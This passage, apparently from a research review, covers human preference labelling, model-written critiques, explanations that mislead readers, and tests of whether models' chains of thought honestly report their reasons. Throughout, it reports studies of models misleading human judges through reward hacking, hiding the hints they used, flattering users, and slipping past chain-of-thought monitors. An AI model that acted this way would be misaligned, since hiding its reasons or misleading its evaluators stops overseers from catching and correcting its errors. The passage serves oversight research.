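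The correlation between reported and calculated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Around half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions of the correlation averaged 0.44. Only three of them predicted 0.80 or higher.

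Nisbett and Wilson's theory implies that an outsider who saw someone's choices should describe their causes as well as the person who made them. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing each participant's choices to an observer, whom they paid for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants therefore seem to have had some information that their choices didn't reveal.

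These conditions favoured accurate reports, because the attributes had names and the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their method correctly, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured, including participants' ratings of their own insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate.

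The results for homes and stockings are compatible. People judging homes reported the features they were trying to weigh, while people judging stockings missed an influence they weren't thinking about. Neither experiment tested both in the same choice. An annotator may therefore be right that accuracy mattered more to her than style, yet not know that length also affected her. If so, developers would get more reliable reasons by naming the relevant qualities before the comparison than by asking an open question afterwards. They would still need to test separately for the effects of length and position. To test for position, for example, they could show the same pair to other annotators in the opposite order.

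Annotators' reasons contain information about their judgements. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested how well a language model could imitate individual evaluators of AI answers. The evaluators' spoken accounts of their reasoning helped more than records of how they had used the page.

### The cost of reasons, and how often raters agree

Those spoken accounts also took by far the most time to collect. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* took an average of just under a minute for each verdict, not counting long pauses, and recording their use of the page took no extra time. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators took about three times as long on a critique as on a label.

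The difference in time can be far smaller. CH-Wang and colleagues timed annotators who compared two long answers to a difficult question. Choosing between the answers took 419 seconds. When annotators also marked the good and bad passages and explained each mark, the whole task took 455 seconds, 9 per cent more. They probably spent most of that time reading, which they had to do in either case. Giving reasons therefore adds proportionally less time when outputs are long and hard to judge than when they are short.

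The extra 36 seconds also produced more training data. After the model had rewritten the disliked passages, each comparison gave an average of 10.4 preference pairs, or one for every 44 seconds of human work. But the pairs from each comparison concern the same question and reflect the same annotator's taste, so they are worth less than ten separate judgements.

Annotators often disagree about which output is better. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 58 per cent of the pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.43 overall, 0.50 on law and regulation, and 0.35 on the arts.

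The paper treats 71.4 per cent as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, but a model that predicts the majority's choice could do better. If the experts share a preference and each independently reports it 83 per cent of the time, two experts agree about 72 per cent of the time. A model that had learned the shared preference would agree with the majority of three experts on 92 per cent of pairs.

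Disagreement does the most damage on close comparisons, which are the ones a reward model learns most from. Wu reversed 30 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the altered data. Most of the signal survived when the reversed labels came from the clearest pairs, but almost none did when they came from the closest pairs. The usual accuracy test can miss smaller problems of this kind. Reversing a random 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points but changed how the reward model ranked 11 per cent of the test pairs.

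None of these studies measured whether annotators who make the same choice also give the same reason. Training on HelpSteer3's critiques depends on such agreement, because it rewards a model for matching one person's main points. If another annotator would have named different faults, part of the reward depends on who wrote the critique.

### Model-written critiques as a help to human judges

Researchers at OpenAI first studied models' reasons as a way to help people judge work that is hard to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to be subtly misleading. However, the models sometimes seemed able to recognise a bad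 summary without being able to write what was wrong with it, so a summary that received no critique could still be flawed.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to find errors in code. For naturally occurring errors in a model's code, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time, and it caught more bugs than the programmers OpenAI paid to review code. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

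Both studies used models that are now old, so their figures are weak evidence of how good current critics are. But it could still be useful to have a critic flag possible faults and a person decide whether they are real. If a critic flags summary A for exceeding the daily limit, the pharmacist can look up the limit in the leaflet. As long as she checks, a false alarm only wastes some of her time.

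### Explanations that support a wrong answer

An explanation that defends an answer may persuade the reader that there is no need to check it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews as positive or negative and answer questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. With the advice, people were more accurate than either they or the system had been alone. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only how confident the system was, but they were more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

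In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to check factual claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages retrieved from a reference source. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the group with explanations worked faster. But when an explanation was wrong, people tended to believe it.

A rise in average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a model writes 100 leaflet summaries, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, a reader accepts 64 of the right ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, judging 76 correctly. With explanations, they accept 72 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, judging 80 correctly. The reader is more accurate overall but accepts 50% more wrong summaries, which are the dangerous ones.

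Models that judge answers show the same effect. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B accepted 58 per cent of the answers to a set of factual questions, though only 23 per cent were correct, and it accepted more when it also saw the reasoning behind them. On school mathematics problems, where 94 per cent of the answers were correct, the reasoning brought some weak judges close to accepting everything. Accepting every answer there gives 94 per cent accuracy, so this looked like an improvement, but weak judges also accepted more answers on a balanced set, where accepting everything would be no better than chance. The paper suggests that reasoning built on an early mistake, such as the doubled painkiller dose, can mislead a judge because each later step follows from the one before.

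People find long reasoning hard to check. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) interviewed people about how they look for errors in models' chains of thought. The participants described the text as long, repetitive and poorly organised, and they lost track when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some read the initial plan first, others went to the key assumptions, and some looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having difficulty. The reasoning gave them claims to check, but to check them they had to search the web or rely on what they already knew.

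Asking readers whether an explanation helped them is a poor test of its value. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's stated trust in a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Researchers therefore need to include wrong answers and count how often readers accept them.

### Models that become more convincing

Training can make the problem worse if people's approval is the reward. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct. RLHF made people more likely to approve the outputs but did not make the outputs correct more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

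The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. This was reward hacking that the researchers had not asked for. The readers had a time limit, and with an hour they might have caught many of the errors.

Larger studies of persuasion also find that text can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured how much conversations with 19 language models changed people's political opinions, and checked the models' factual claims. Training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In a 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more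 persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. If a model can be this persuasive without being right, a reader's conviction is weak evidence that its answer is correct.

### Checking, expertise and opposing arguments

Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. For hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI showed its route, because following a route is much quicker than finding one. For easy mazes, showing the route made little difference, because people could solve the maze almost as quickly as they could check an answer.

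In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model linked to sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Training a model to write smoother explanations could therefore remove contradictions that warn readers about wrong answers, even if the answers stayed the same.

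Readers who know the subject have more to check an explanation against, but expertise isn't always enough. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems, using advice from an AI model. When the researchers made the model systematically biased, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. Adding images that highlighted what the model had relied on recovered only about 2 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance. The images often showed evidence of the fault by highlighting irrelevant parts of the X-ray. But most of the clinicians didn't know that AI models could be biased in this way, so many may not have expected it.

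Some studies also show the reader the case against the answer. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. People relied less on wrong explanations as a result, but did no better than people who read the retrieved passages. The benefit was larger in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), where two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. They also did better than judges who heard from only one model, which argued for an answer that might be wrong. The tasks differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but part of the gap may be because a program checked the debaters' quotations against the story, while Si's participants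 had nothing to help them decide which of ChatGPT's two explanations to believe.

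## Tests of whether a model's stated reasons drove its answer

If a model's explanation is that it took a dose from the adult section of a leaflet, the leaflet can't show whether it did. Researchers therefore test such explanations by changing either the supposed cause or the reasoning text and checking whether the answer changes.

### Faithful, plausible, correct and monitorable

If the model guessed "one tablet" without reading the dosage section, its claim that it used the section for adults is unfaithful. The claim is still plausible, because a careful reader would use that section and the dose is correct. "Most painkillers have this dose, so I used it" would be a faithful explanation, although it describes a bad way to summarise a leaflet.

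Monitorability depends partly on the monitor, the person or program that reads a model's reasoning to detect some problem. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) define monitorability by how accurately the monitor can predict a chosen property of the model's behavior, such as why it gave an answer, which steps it took, or whether its output is harmful.

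A monitor can sometimes get the information it needs from unfaithful reasoning. Suppose a doctor's note in the prompt recommends two tablets, and the model writes "The note says two, and my own calculation agrees" without having calculated anything. The claim about the calculation is false, but the reader still learns that the note may have influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that a monitor can also fail when the reasoning is faithful, because the reasoning and the task may be too difficult for it to judge. On security tasks, a jury of language models fell short even though it could see the reference answer. Experts or better tools might have done better, so anyone who claims that a model is monitorable should say which monitor they mean.

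### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. If the model then explains its choice of C without mentioning the professor, its explanation leaves out what probably changed the answer.

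Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), their hints included attributing an answer to an authority and arranging the answers to worked examples in a pattern. The hints changed models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models rarely mentioned the hints. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes this as a test of a simple picture in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. A hint that changes the answer without being mentioned must either bypass the written reasoning or influence it. The rest of the reasoning could still be accurate.

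In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted six types of hint in questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

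These hints pointed to wrong answers, so they conflicted with the model's own reasoning, which gave it a reason to mention them. According to Young, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it mentioned harmful hints 95 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. A test that uses only wrong hints may therefore miss most cases in which a model uses a hint without mentioning it.

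### Changing the reasoning text

Lanham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, took another approach in 2023 and interfered with the reasoning itself. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, lists four of their interventions, which would look like this for the painkiller:

| Intervention | Example | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short or remove it | Stop after "each tablet contains 200 mg" and ask for the dose | The model didn't need the missing steps |
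| Insert an error | Change the daily limit from 600 mg to 1,200 mg | The answer may not depend on the stated limit |
| Paraphrase | Replace "limit" with "maximum" | The exact wording carried no hidden information |
| Use filler | Replace the steps with dots | The model didn't need the content of the steps |

Lanham and colleagues found that how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied greatly from task to task. But such tests can't show that the written reasoning includes every influence. A model could use each step of its dose calculation and still base its answer partly on the doctor's note. If researchers insert an error and the answer doesn't change, that result is also ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down.

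Mehta ran the simplest version of this test on 100 school mathematics problems, comparing each model's answer after reasoning with its answer when told to give only a number. The answers differed 54 per cent of the time for GPT-5.2, 44 per cent for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Mehta counts a changed answer as faithful reasoning and an unchanged one as unfaithful. That is too strong, because a model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still use its reasoning when it writes some. The test is better evidence of how often a model needs to reason in writing.

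Even as a measure of need, the figures look unstable. When Mehta sampled five lines of reasoning per problem instead of one, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 27 to 89 per cent. The model produced each line separately under the same settings, so the average should hardly have changed, and something else in the runs probably differed.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Many reasons imply a rule that researchers can test. If a model advises a patient against a painkiller "because she has had a stomach ulcer", its advice should change when researchers remove the ulcer from her record, unless she has another condition that rules out the painkiller. If the advice stays the same and no such condition exists, the ulcer wasn't the reason.

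*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a version of this test that doesn't require anyone to spell out the rule. A second model sees a question with the first model's answer and reasoning, and predicts how the first model will answer a similar question. Researchers compare these predictions with ones the second model makes without seeing the reasoning. If it is right 70 per cent of the time without the reasoning and 85 per cent with it, the reasoning contains information about how the first model decides. But the test can't detect an influence that is the same in every version of the question, such as a doctor's note that appears in all of them.

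### Twelve models and five written hints

In *Lie to Me*, Young repeated the Anthropic test on twelve openly available reasoning models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints. One hint only moved the wrong answer to the first position, and Young left it out of the main analysis. The five written hints produced 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer.

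Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. By this measure, models acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of cases, ranging from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B have the same number of parameters, but QwQ acknowledged the hint in 56 per cent of cases and OLMo in 81 per cent.

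DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, which could account for much of the gap. The hint about a stolen answer key included an instruction to use the information, which makes a mention more likely.

Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and any change to a prompt can change the answer to a hard question. If one run in ten changed for unrelated reasons, and a third of those changes were to the hinted option, that would account for about 200 of the 650 switches that followed a hint saying the model had given the same answer earlier. The test would count these explanations as unfaithful if they didn't mention the hint.

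The method of detecting mentions matters at least as much. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A list of text patterns found mentions in 74 per cent. Adding a panel of three models to judge the cases without a match raised this to 83 per cent. Sonnet, used alone to judge every case, found mentions in 70 per cent.

| Hint | Switches | Patterns, then panel | Sonnet |
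|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer earlier | 650 | 69% | 36% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 97% | 54% |
| A data tag marks it as the answer | 1,531 | 60% | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 81% | 78% |
| A stolen answer key lists it | 3,232 | 88% | 79% |

The cases involving the professor show most clearly why the methods disagree. A model might write "The professor says C. Let me check", then argue for C. The pattern method counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. Sonnet was supposed to count it only if the reasoning gave the professor's view as a reason for the answer. In 883 of the 2,034 cases, the pattern method found an acknowledgement and Sonnet didn't, while the reverse happened twice.

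A monitor looking for possible influences may need only a mention, but a claim of faithfulness also requires reliance. Neither study compared the methods with human labels, so neither shows how often Sonnet recognised reliance correctly.

Which model ranks as most faithful also depends partly on the detection method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first when scored by patterns and panel but seventh when scored by Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. These shifts contradict *Lie to Me*'s description of the rankings as stable.

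### Mentions that don't reach the answer

Reasoning models usually write a long passage of thinking and then a short answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for words related to the hint, using the same models and questions and a slightly different set of 10,506 cases:

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
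| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which hint-related words appeared only in the thinking ranged from 20 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 95 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B used such words in its thinking in 93 per cent of cases, but in none of its 819 answers. A user who sees only the answer would therefore miss most of the evidence.

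Young read more than 60 cases closely and found that, for the models with the largest gaps, most answers that didn't mention the hint were just a letter. The prompt had told models to select exactly one answer, so a reply of "C" is weak evidence of concealment. A smaller number of answers were misleading. In one medical question, DeepSeek-R1's thinking supported one option, but its answer chose the hinted option and justified it with a mechanism that appeared nowhere in the thinking. GPT-OSS-120B once wrote in its thinking that it would not mention that an option was false, "to avoid confusion".

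The word search probably overstates how often the thinking acknowledges a hint. Its list includes "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in several thousand words of reasoning without referring to the hint. This is probably worst for the hint about an earlier answer, where "consistent" counts as a mention. The method again makes a large difference for the professor's hint, which is the most openly acknowledged hint by word search but the second least by Sonnet's judgement.

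### Which steps change the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps in a chain of thought. They compared completions from just before and just after each step, as developers do to score steps without human labels, and used 50 from each point. The importance of a step is how much it changes the chance of the original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong:

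P(original answer | reasoning including the step) − P(original answer | reasoning before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model considered whether its setup contained an error, and the probability didn't change. Later, in nearly the same words, it considered whether the coordinates of one point were wrong. This uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

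Steps with such effects were rare. In one test set, fewer than 2 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B changed the probability by more than 10 points. Du and colleagues asked larger models to find these steps from the text, and the best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. They then trained models for the task. Of the steps that the better trained models ranked in the top 0.5 per cent, 55 to 60 per cent were important when the original answer was wrong, but only 8 to 16 per cent were when it was right. Wrong answers often depended on the last step, where the model just stated an answer, and such a step may be easier to spot. The researchers didn't test whether people can find the important steps.

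Another experiment combined this measure with a planted cue. Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 personal stories in which most readers had thought the author was in the wrong, with or without a cue suggesting that the author was not. The cue raised agreement with its suggestion from 37 to 95 per cent, while the share of responses with at least one important step fell from 58 to 15 per cent. With the cue, the outcome was usually predictable before the reasoning began, so even a response that mentioned the cue might contain no step that affected the outcome.

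A step with zero importance may still have affected the answer. If a model almost always gets a sum right, writing the sum down barely changes the probability of the answer, even though the answer may depend on it. Du and colleagues recognise this, but they also conclude that thinking and greater model size help mainly by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". Their completions still included reasoning, so a high probability at the first step shows that success was likely, but the model may still have needed the reasoning to succeed.

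### Tasks too hard to do without writing

Copying a professor's answer requires no intermediate steps, so a model can do it without showing this in its written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful in this way. Emmons and colleagues made a related argument that year, which Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) summarise in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*.

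A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next word. If a task fits within that limit, the model can settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to justify it. If the task needs more, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and build on them. The reasoning is then part of the computation, and a reader can see it. Many of the harmful acts developers most want to catch, such as sabotaging a project undetected, would probably take planning that the model has to write out. If so, a model's failure to mention an easy hint it used is weak evidence about whether a monitor would catch those acts.

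Emmons and colleagues tested whether stated reasons drove the answers that Google's Gemini models gave to GPQA questions. A simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. A complex hint gave a rule for working out the wrong answer, for instance that its position is the remainder when 7 × 13 is divided by 4. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They followed complex hints hardly more often than chance, and when they did, they often wrote out the calculation.

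Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on eleven models from six families, using questions that each model could usually answer. They measured how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it, minus how often it picked the same option without a hint. For simple hints, this difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always said so in its reasoning. These results support the argument, as does Du and colleagues' finding that responses to hard mathematics problems contain important steps more often than responses to easy ones.

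However, Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether a model ignores a complex hint because it can't decode the hint silently or because it is less inclined to follow a suspicious instruction after spelling it out. Models also seldom follow complex hints at all, which partly explains the low rates of silent following.

Further tests by Dhoot and colleagues fit the argument less well. They wrote five kinds of complex hint at three levels of difficulty and measured how much reasoning improved each model's ability to decode them. If models write out their use of a hint because they need to, they should do so less when they can decode it without reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues found no such relationship. Silent following never exceeded 30 per cent for any combination of model and hint type, even when the model could decode the hint at once. This is encouraging for monitoring, but it suggests that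 models often mention hints out of habit, which further training could remove more easily than it could remove a limit on computation.

Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the eleven models needed it to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 could nearly always do so without it. A developer who has shown that one model must write out its work for a task can't assume the same of the next model. Du and colleagues report that earlier intervention tests showed more evidence of unfaithfulness in larger models, which we would expect if larger models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

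Dhoot and colleagues also tested four training stages of OLMo-3. After training on examples of reasoning, the model followed simple hints most often but was also most open about it. It often worked out the right answer, noticed the conflict with the hint and wrote that it would follow the hint. Direct preference optimisation then made it follow hints less often but conceal their influence more. It tended to argue for the hinted answer as if it had reached that answer itself. Later reinforcement learning didn't restore the openness. This is only one family of models, but in it training on preferences made the stated reasons more plausible and less faithful.

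### Influences that necessary reasoning leaves out

A model may need written reasoning to complete a task, but some factors can influence its answer without written reasoning. For example, a model might have to write out conversions and comparisons of laboratory values before it can diagnose a patient, while the patient's sex could still shift the final choice in a single step.

Bürger and colleagues looked for such cases with four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. They had a model diagnose the same case many times with an attribute in the record and many times without it. If p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the attribute and p₀ the rate without it, then at least

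R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct diagnoses made with the attribute must owe something to it. If the rates are 50 and 40 per cent, R is 0.2. A monitor should then find the attribute's influence stated in at least a fifth of the correct responses. If only 2 per cent state it, the monitorability score is 0.02 / 0.2, or 0.1. The researchers counted reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct answer without it.

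On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct responses that the model could reach only by reasoning, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24 per cent. The model therefore couldn't have settled on these answers first and justified them afterwards, yet its responses almost never stated either influence. The method measures influence across sets of responses, so it can't identify which individual diagnoses depended on the patient's sex. It also relies on a language model to detect whether a response states an influence, and such judgements can vary a great deal.

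This result refutes the broad claim that necessary reasoning is monitorable, but is compatible with the narrower claim Emmons and colleagues tested. Their complex hints took several steps to decode, and those steps had to appear somewhere. Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitoring will work if the influence itself needs enough consecutive steps of reasoning. They also found failures in a stricter test for influences that can't act separately from the reasoning, perhaps because such influences slightly bias many steps without being the subject of any.

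*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proof. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property of the output that the monitor wants to predict. The information that the reasoning carries about the output splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

If the reasoning is necessary, the left-hand side is above zero, but the first term on the right, the part about the property, need not be. For example, a page of reasoning about a painkiller's dose could determine most of a summary without indicating whether the summary will leave out the ulcer warning.

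Reading a model's chain of thought is probably better for catching an elaborate plan than a bias. A plan to sabotage a project would take many steps, while a preference for one kind of patient could affect an answer without any. Monitoring is also harder because the tasks that require the most written reasoning are often the hardest for anyone else to follow.

### Asking a model to justify an answer

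Researchers often treat chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did so, and in medicine an influence that the model doesn't mention could affect a patient's treatment.

Readers can check the claims in a justification whether or not those claims drove the answer. Reasoning written before the answer is more useful than an explanation written afterwards, especially on tasks that the model can't do without it. If the provider shows the model's thinking, it is also worth reading, since the final answer often omits influences that the thinking mentions.

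If a model's justification doesn't mention a factor, that is poor evidence that the factor had no effect on its answer. Asking the model "Did the patient's sex affect your answer?" only produces another stated reason. A hospital can test for an effect by removing the patient's sex from the record, running the model many times on both versions and comparing the answers. If the model's true rates of giving a diagnosis were 50 per cent on one version and 40 per cent on the other, it would take about 200 runs of each for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

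## Experiments that train models to report their reasons accurately

Researchers can test whether a stated reason drove an answer by removing the supposed cause and running the model again. They can also turn the result into a training signal that scores true reasons above false ones. An ordinary reward model can't do this, because it scores the text of an output without information about how the policy produced it. If a false reason reads better than the true one, training with such a reward model favours the false one.

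### A reward for not mentioning the solution

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B algebra problems, each with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told the model not to use it. The model used the solutions anyway. Its accuracy was 18 percentage points higher than when the book contained the solution to a different problem, but the share of answers that acknowledged using the book differed by less than 2 points between the two cases.

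A reward model then encouraged this concealment by giving correct answers high scores, but lower ones if they acknowledged using the book. When it picked the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose from 75 to 94 per cent and acknowledgement fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. Some of the accuracy gain did not come from using the book, because picking the best of 16 also helped when the solution was missing.

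The effect is clearer in a task where the model, told not to rely on stereotypes, chose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone such as a toolmaker. Naming the profession raised the share of stereotyped answers by 8 percentage points before selection and by 21 points after it. The rate of acknowledgement rose only from 23 to 30 per cent.

Ferreira and colleagues' remedy is to give the reward model an input showing whether the policy's answer changes when the forbidden information is removed. They report that this reduced misleading explanations in both tasks. However, developers have to know in advance which information to remove.

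Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning text can lead it to leave them out while still acting on them.

### Training models to mention hints

Turpin and colleagues tried to make a model mention the hints it follows. Llama-3.1-8B answered questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. When the hint changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention it, Claude Sonnet 4 took the reasoning Llama had written without the hint and edited it to say that the hint had changed the answer. When the hint changed nothing, the researchers left the reasoning written without the hint unchanged. They fine-tuned Llama on these examples, which covered two types of hint.

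After that came reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward. If a question had a hint, the model earned the reward by giving the wrong answer the hint pointed to. The researchers wanted to know how often it would do this without saying so:

silent use = share of answers that follow the hint × (1 − share of those that mention it)

The figures below are averages over hints that were not in the fine-tuning data.

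| Fine-tuning before the faulty reward | Mention rate, before → after | Silent use, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| To ignore hints | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| To mention hints | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

Teaching the model to ignore hints looked like the best method only until training began to reward following them. All three models then followed the hints at least 99 per cent of the time. This faulty reward did not discourage models from mentioning the hints, because a model could mention a hint and still earn it.

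The 94 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because by the end of training nearly every answer followed the hint, so a model that always mentioned the hint would have been right every time. Earlier checkpoints are a better test, because some of their answers didn't depend on the hint. Turpin and colleagues averaged the share of influenced answers that mentioned the hint with the share of uninfluenced answers that didn't. Guessing would score 50 per cent on this measure. The model scored 68 per cent before training with the faulty reward, reached 77 during training and fell to 57 as it began to mention hints almost every time. The mentions also became vaguer. Early in training, the model usually named the answer it would otherwise have given, but later it often noted only that there was a hint.

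The training data is also partly made up. Claude could infer from the changed answer that the hint had mattered, but it had to invent an explanation of how. The model may therefore have learned to name a true cause while making up how it led to the answer.

### A counterfactual check from start to finish

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning that lets a reader predict its answers. A second model, the simulator, reads a question with the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicts how the first model will answer an edited version of the question. The score is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it's wrong.

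In one example, a woman eats a donut her husband was saving for the morning, then teases him about it. The user asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds that they think the answer is no. GPT-OSS-120B answers "No". The edit removes the user's opinion from the prompt.

| Step | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Eating the donut was rude but minor | Most people would call it unacceptable, but the user disagrees, so the answer will follow the user |
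| Answer to the original question | No | No |
| Edited input | The same question without the user's opinion | The same |
| Predicted answer | No | Yes |
| Actual answer | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 0 | 1 |

To find out whether the reasoning helped, Hase and Potts have the simulator predict again from the question and answer alone. Without the reasoning, an answer of "No" will probably lead it to predict "No" for the edited question too, and score 0. The trained model's reasoning then adds 1 − 0 = 1. Training gives extra weight to examples where the reasoning changes the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

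When reasoning scores 0, an untrained copy of the policy rewrites it, with up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction. Training then minimises

−R × log P(good reasoning and answer) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − P(bad reasoning and answer))

where R is the weight of the example. This makes the version that passed more probable and the one that failed less probable.

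The check confirms that the user's opinion changed the answer, but it doesn't confirm the rest of the reasoning, such as the claim that the act is unacceptable because the husband had said he would save the donut. Testing that claim would take another edit, in which he hadn't said so. The reward also doesn't discourage flattery. The trained model still gives the user the answer she wanted, but its reasoning now includes her opinion as a reason for the answer.

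### How far the training carries over

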